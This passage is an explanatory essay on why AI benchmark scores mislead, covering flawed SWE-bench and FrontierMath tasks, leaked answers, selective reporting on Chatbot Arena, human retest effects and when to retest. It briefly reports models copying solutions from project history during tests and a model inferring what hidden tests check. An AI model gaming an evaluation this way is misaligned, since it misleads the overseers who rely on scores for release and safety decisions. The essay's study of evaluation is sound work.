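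None of these changes affected customers who used the models through Anthropic's API. A tester using the API would have got the same scores in March as in February, while users of the finished product complained that it had become forgetful. Both accounts come from Anthropic, which says it never lowers quality on purpose to save capacity. Outsiders can't fully check that claim, but they can run their own tests on the finished product.

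### When the test is wrong

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 500 bug-fixing problems that Bjarnason and colleagues used for their repeated runs. OpenAI had helped choose these problems in 2024, after experts reviewed 1,699 candidates and discarded those they judged flawed. The audit covered 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

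The most common problem was that tests required details that the task description didn't mention. In one case, the scoring program checked for a function called `get_annotation`, but the description didn't give that name, so a correct repair with another name failed. In other cases, the description covered one fault and the scoring program checked for three.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI picked, which were ones its model often failed. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the 500 in the whole benchmark. If all 82 were impossible without inside knowledge, the highest honest score would be 83.6%. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, which may have been because few fair problems were left to solve, rather than because AI progress in programming was slowing down.

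OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited it too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks to be broken, while human engineers counted 249. OpenAI put the share of broken tasks at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit, estimates that 15% to 24% of tasks are unsolvable. The estimates differ partly because OpenAI's also includes tasks that are too easy to pass because the scoring program doesn't check the whole repair.

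The scores show that many of the broken tasks could still be passed. The best result on the public tasks was 80.3%, or about 587 of the 731. The agents counted fewer broken tasks than the engineers did, but even their count leaves only 531 sound tasks, so the top model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. On the engineers' count, it passed at least 105. It may have guessed unstated requirements, passed with incomplete repairs, or already had the answers.

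Mathematics benchmarks have had similar trouble. FrontierMath consists of very hard problems that professional mathematicians wrote and checked. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* warned that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human checks, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reported corrections to 135 problems and the removal of 12, together 42% of the original 350. Epoch AI found that models kept roughly the same order on the corrected set but that all their scores rose, so some of their earlier fails were false fails. The old scores were therefore mostly right for ranking models but understated how much mathematics AI could do.

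AI systems helped find the errors in both SWE-bench Pro and FrontierMath. People tend to discover the worst faults in a hard test only once models are good enough to help look for them.

### Leaked answers and full marks

A test also loses value when its answers get into training data. Suppose one model has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test and can solve half of unfamiliar problems. It will score 60%, the same as a model that has memorised none of the answers and can solve 60% of unfamiliar problems. A firm that wants to use a model on its own private software would do better with the second, but it couldn't tell that from the scores.

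The SWE-bench problems come from public software projects, so anyone can read the fixes. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each problem for up to 15 turns to see what they could recall. Each model could, for some problems, reproduce the human programmer's fix or exact details of the description. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's identification number. Recalling an answer under questioning doesn't prove that a model would use it during a test, but OpenAI also found that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen.

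OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One required a setting called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that the software's developers had added that setting in about version 4.1, and the conclusion that the hidden tests would check for it. Faulty scoring and leaked answers are therefore worse together than separately, because a model that has memorised the project's history passes faulty tasks that a model without that knowledge fails.

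Models can also find answers during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, had dropped SWE-bench Pro before OpenAI's audit because some models copied solutions from the projects' history. Testers can prevent this by removing the history from the files, but they can't remove solutions a model learned in training.

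Keeping questions private helps, although someone always has access. Epoch AI keeps all but 12 of the FrontierMath problems unpublished, but OpenAI paid for the benchmark's development and has exclusive access to some of the problems. Test makers can also ask questions that nobody has answered. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* presents 68 open problems, written in a language called Lean that lets a computer check any proof. These problems have no answers to leak, but if one is mistranslated into Lean, a model could prove the wrong statement. Each problem also works only once, because the first published solution can end up in the next model's training data. Failing to solve a problem shows little about a model, since no mathematician has solved it either.

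A test becomes *saturated* when the best systems score so highly that it can no longer separate them. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the hardest part of the corrected FrontierMath, leaving only about five problems on which a better model could outscore it. The best score on SWE-bench Pro also rose quickly, from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A saturated test still shows that two models scoring 95% can solve those problems, but one of them may be far better at harder ones.

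### Choosing the best of many results

Repeating a test reduces the effect of luck only if the tester uses all the results. Suppose a weak bookkeeping system has a 17% chance of passing a test by luck. If its developer gives it five separate tests and publishes only the best result, the chance of a published pass rises to about 60%.

The same thing happens when a developer tests many versions of a model. Suppose the versions are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The table shows how far the best score will exceed the true average.

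| Versions tested | Expected excess, in standard deviations | Expected excess, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.3 |
| 27 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena let a few companies test unreleased versions of their models privately and publish only the scores they chose. Chatbot Arena is a public site where users see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Meta tested 27 versions there in the run-up to releasing its Llama 4 models. In the paper's simulation, picking the best of ten versions raised the published score by about 100 points. On the site's chess-style scale, a model that truly led another by 100 points would win about 64% of the votes between them.

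Part of such a gain can be real, because one version may be better than the rest, and choosing it is ordinary product development. If the versions in the table above also differed in true quality, with a standard deviation of one point, the highest scorer of ten would be about 2.8 points above the average on the first test but only about 0.9 points above it on a new one. The developer can therefore use the first scores to choose a version, test that version again, and publish only the second score.

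Singh and colleagues propose that the site publish every private score and limit each company to, for example, three private versions at a time. The limit would reduce the distortion but not remove it, as the table's first row shows. Publishing the scores would help more, because readers could see how many versions each company tried to get its best score. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise. They disclose this, and that Cohere submitted its own private versions to measure the effect.

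Companies with more models on the site also collect more of its questions and votes. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data. When they raised the share of such data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test built from similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The experiment shows how much a company could gain from training on such data, but it doesn't show whether any company has done so.

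### Practice effects in people

People also do better when they retake a test. Sommer and Arendasy (2025), in *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, report average gains of 0.37 to 0.42 standard deviations (about six IQ points) when people retake an identical ability test, and 0.22 to 0.23 (a little over three points) when they take a different form. According to *The Impact of Situational Test Anxiety on Retest Effects*, scores on many ability tests rise until about the third attempt and then level off.

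*Response Time Reduction Due to Retesting in Mental Speed Tests* lists three possible causes of faster responses on a retest: the person's ability has improved, distractions such as unfamiliarity have less influence, or the person has learned tricks that work only on that test. Sommer and Arendasy favour the last, because the gains don't seem to carry over to broader abilities. They also say that when test takers memorise questions and pass them on, the questions become easier and distinguish less well between strong and weak candidates, and the test starts to measure memory.

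A deployed language model usually doesn't get better by taking a test, because its parameters stay fixed while it answers. Scores can improve when the developer studies the failures, adjusts the prompt or trains the next model on similar questions. These gains don't have to level off after three attempts, and a model that has memorised the answers can score 100%.

Sommer and Arendasy report that when people retake a test in an alternate form that changes only surface features, their scores often rise almost as much as they would on an identical form. This should concern designers of AI tests, because changing the names and amounts in a bookkeeping question may trip up a model that has memorised the answer, but not one that has learned the template. The tester would also need questions with a different structure, such as one about a refund that arrives in a foreign currency after the accounts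 have closed.

### Fixed questions, fresh questions and a link between them

Evaluators who reuse the same questions every year can compare this year's system with last year's, but the answers may have leaked in the meantime. New questions largely avoid this problem, but then evaluators can't tell whether a lower score means a weaker system or a harder test. A common design mixes repeated and new questions.

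| | Common questions | This year's new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's system | 60% (last year) | Not yet tested |
| This year's system | 75% | 66% |

The new system scored 75% on the common questions, 15 points more than last year's system, but only 66% on the new questions. Either the new questions are harder or the answers to the common ones have leaked. The evaluator can find out which by giving the new questions to last year's system. If it scores 51%, the new questions are nine points harder and the 15-point improvement is probably real. If it scores 60%, as it did on the common questions, the two sets are equally hard, the real improvement is about six points, and leaked answers may account for the other nine.

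This check is possible only if the old system still exists. The experimenters who wanted to repeat their Turing test with GPT-4.5 found that OpenAI had withdrawn the model. Evaluators then have to rely on the common questions alone and keep them very secure. Human testing programmes spread the risk by rotating several pools of questions, but Sommer and Arendasy point out that this requires a great many questions and constant checking.

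Repeated testing also costs money, so testers have to choose which tasks to repeat. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) studied results from eight agent benchmarks and kept only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier attempts had passed. If a fraction *p* of attempts succeed, the information a task gives about ability is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). This product is 0.25 when half of attempts pass, 0.09 when 90% pass, and zero when all pass or all fail, in which case the task can't help rank the agents.

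The shorter tests had 44% to 70% fewer tasks but ranked the agents in nearly the same order as the full tests, with an average rank correlation of 0.94. Keeping only the hardest tasks gave a much lower correlation of 0.64. Scores were harder to predict than rankings. When Ndzomga chose tasks using some harnesses and then predicted results for a new one, even the best methods explained only 65% of the variation in full-test scores, although their rank correlation was still 0.92.

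A shorter test of this kind can show a buyer which of two agents is probably better, but not whether either makes few enough mistakes for the software firm to let it keep accounts unsupervised. The method may also work less well for the agents at the top of the ranking. If the two best agents both pass 95% of the mid-range tasks, the tasks that separate them are probably among the hard ones that Ndzomga's rule removes. Ndzomga recommends going back to the full benchmark after a large jump in ability, and choosing new tasks if the rank correlation with the full test falls below 0.75.

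### When to test again

Testing on a fixed schedule works badly for temporary faults. The bug that deleted Claude's earlier reasoning lasted 15 days, and the word limits lasted four. A test on one random day each month would have had about a 50% chance of coinciding with the bug and a 13% chance with the limits. With a test every six months, the chances would have been about 8% and 2%. To detect either fault, the test would also have had to run on the finished product and, for the bug, in a session that had been idle for an hour.

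It makes more sense to test whenever something changes. After the 2026 problems, Anthropic promised to run broad tests on each model whenever it alters Claude Code's standing instructions, and to introduce risky changes gradually. It also wants more of its staff to use the same version as the public. Testing after known changes wouldn't catch a change that nobody expects to matter, such as the routine adjustment on 29 August 2025 that made the routing fault much worse. To catch those, Anthropic had promised after the earlier faults to test its live systems continuously.

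Customers often don't know when a developer has changed something, so they also need to retest on a schedule. Suppose the software firm knows that its bookkeeping system gets 95% of entries right. Each week it has an accountant check 200 new entries, and it investigates if at least 16 are wrong. If accuracy drops to 90%, one week's check will detect the drop about 86% of the time. If nothing has changed, the check will raise a false alarm about 4% of the time, or roughly twice a year. After any alarm, the firm can check another 200 entries before it blames the developer.

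Claims about what AI in general can do go out of date faster than claims about one product. The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose by an average of about seven points a month, so a six-month-old figure for the best available model could have been about 40 points too low. Flawed tasks and leaked answers may have inflated that rise, but a newer score on the same benchmark would have the same faults. OpenAI uses evaluations like these to decide whether its models are safe to release, and warns that flawed ones can misrepresent what a model can do. Before repeating an old test for such a decision, evaluators should read a sample of failed and successful attempts at it to check that the scoring is still sound.
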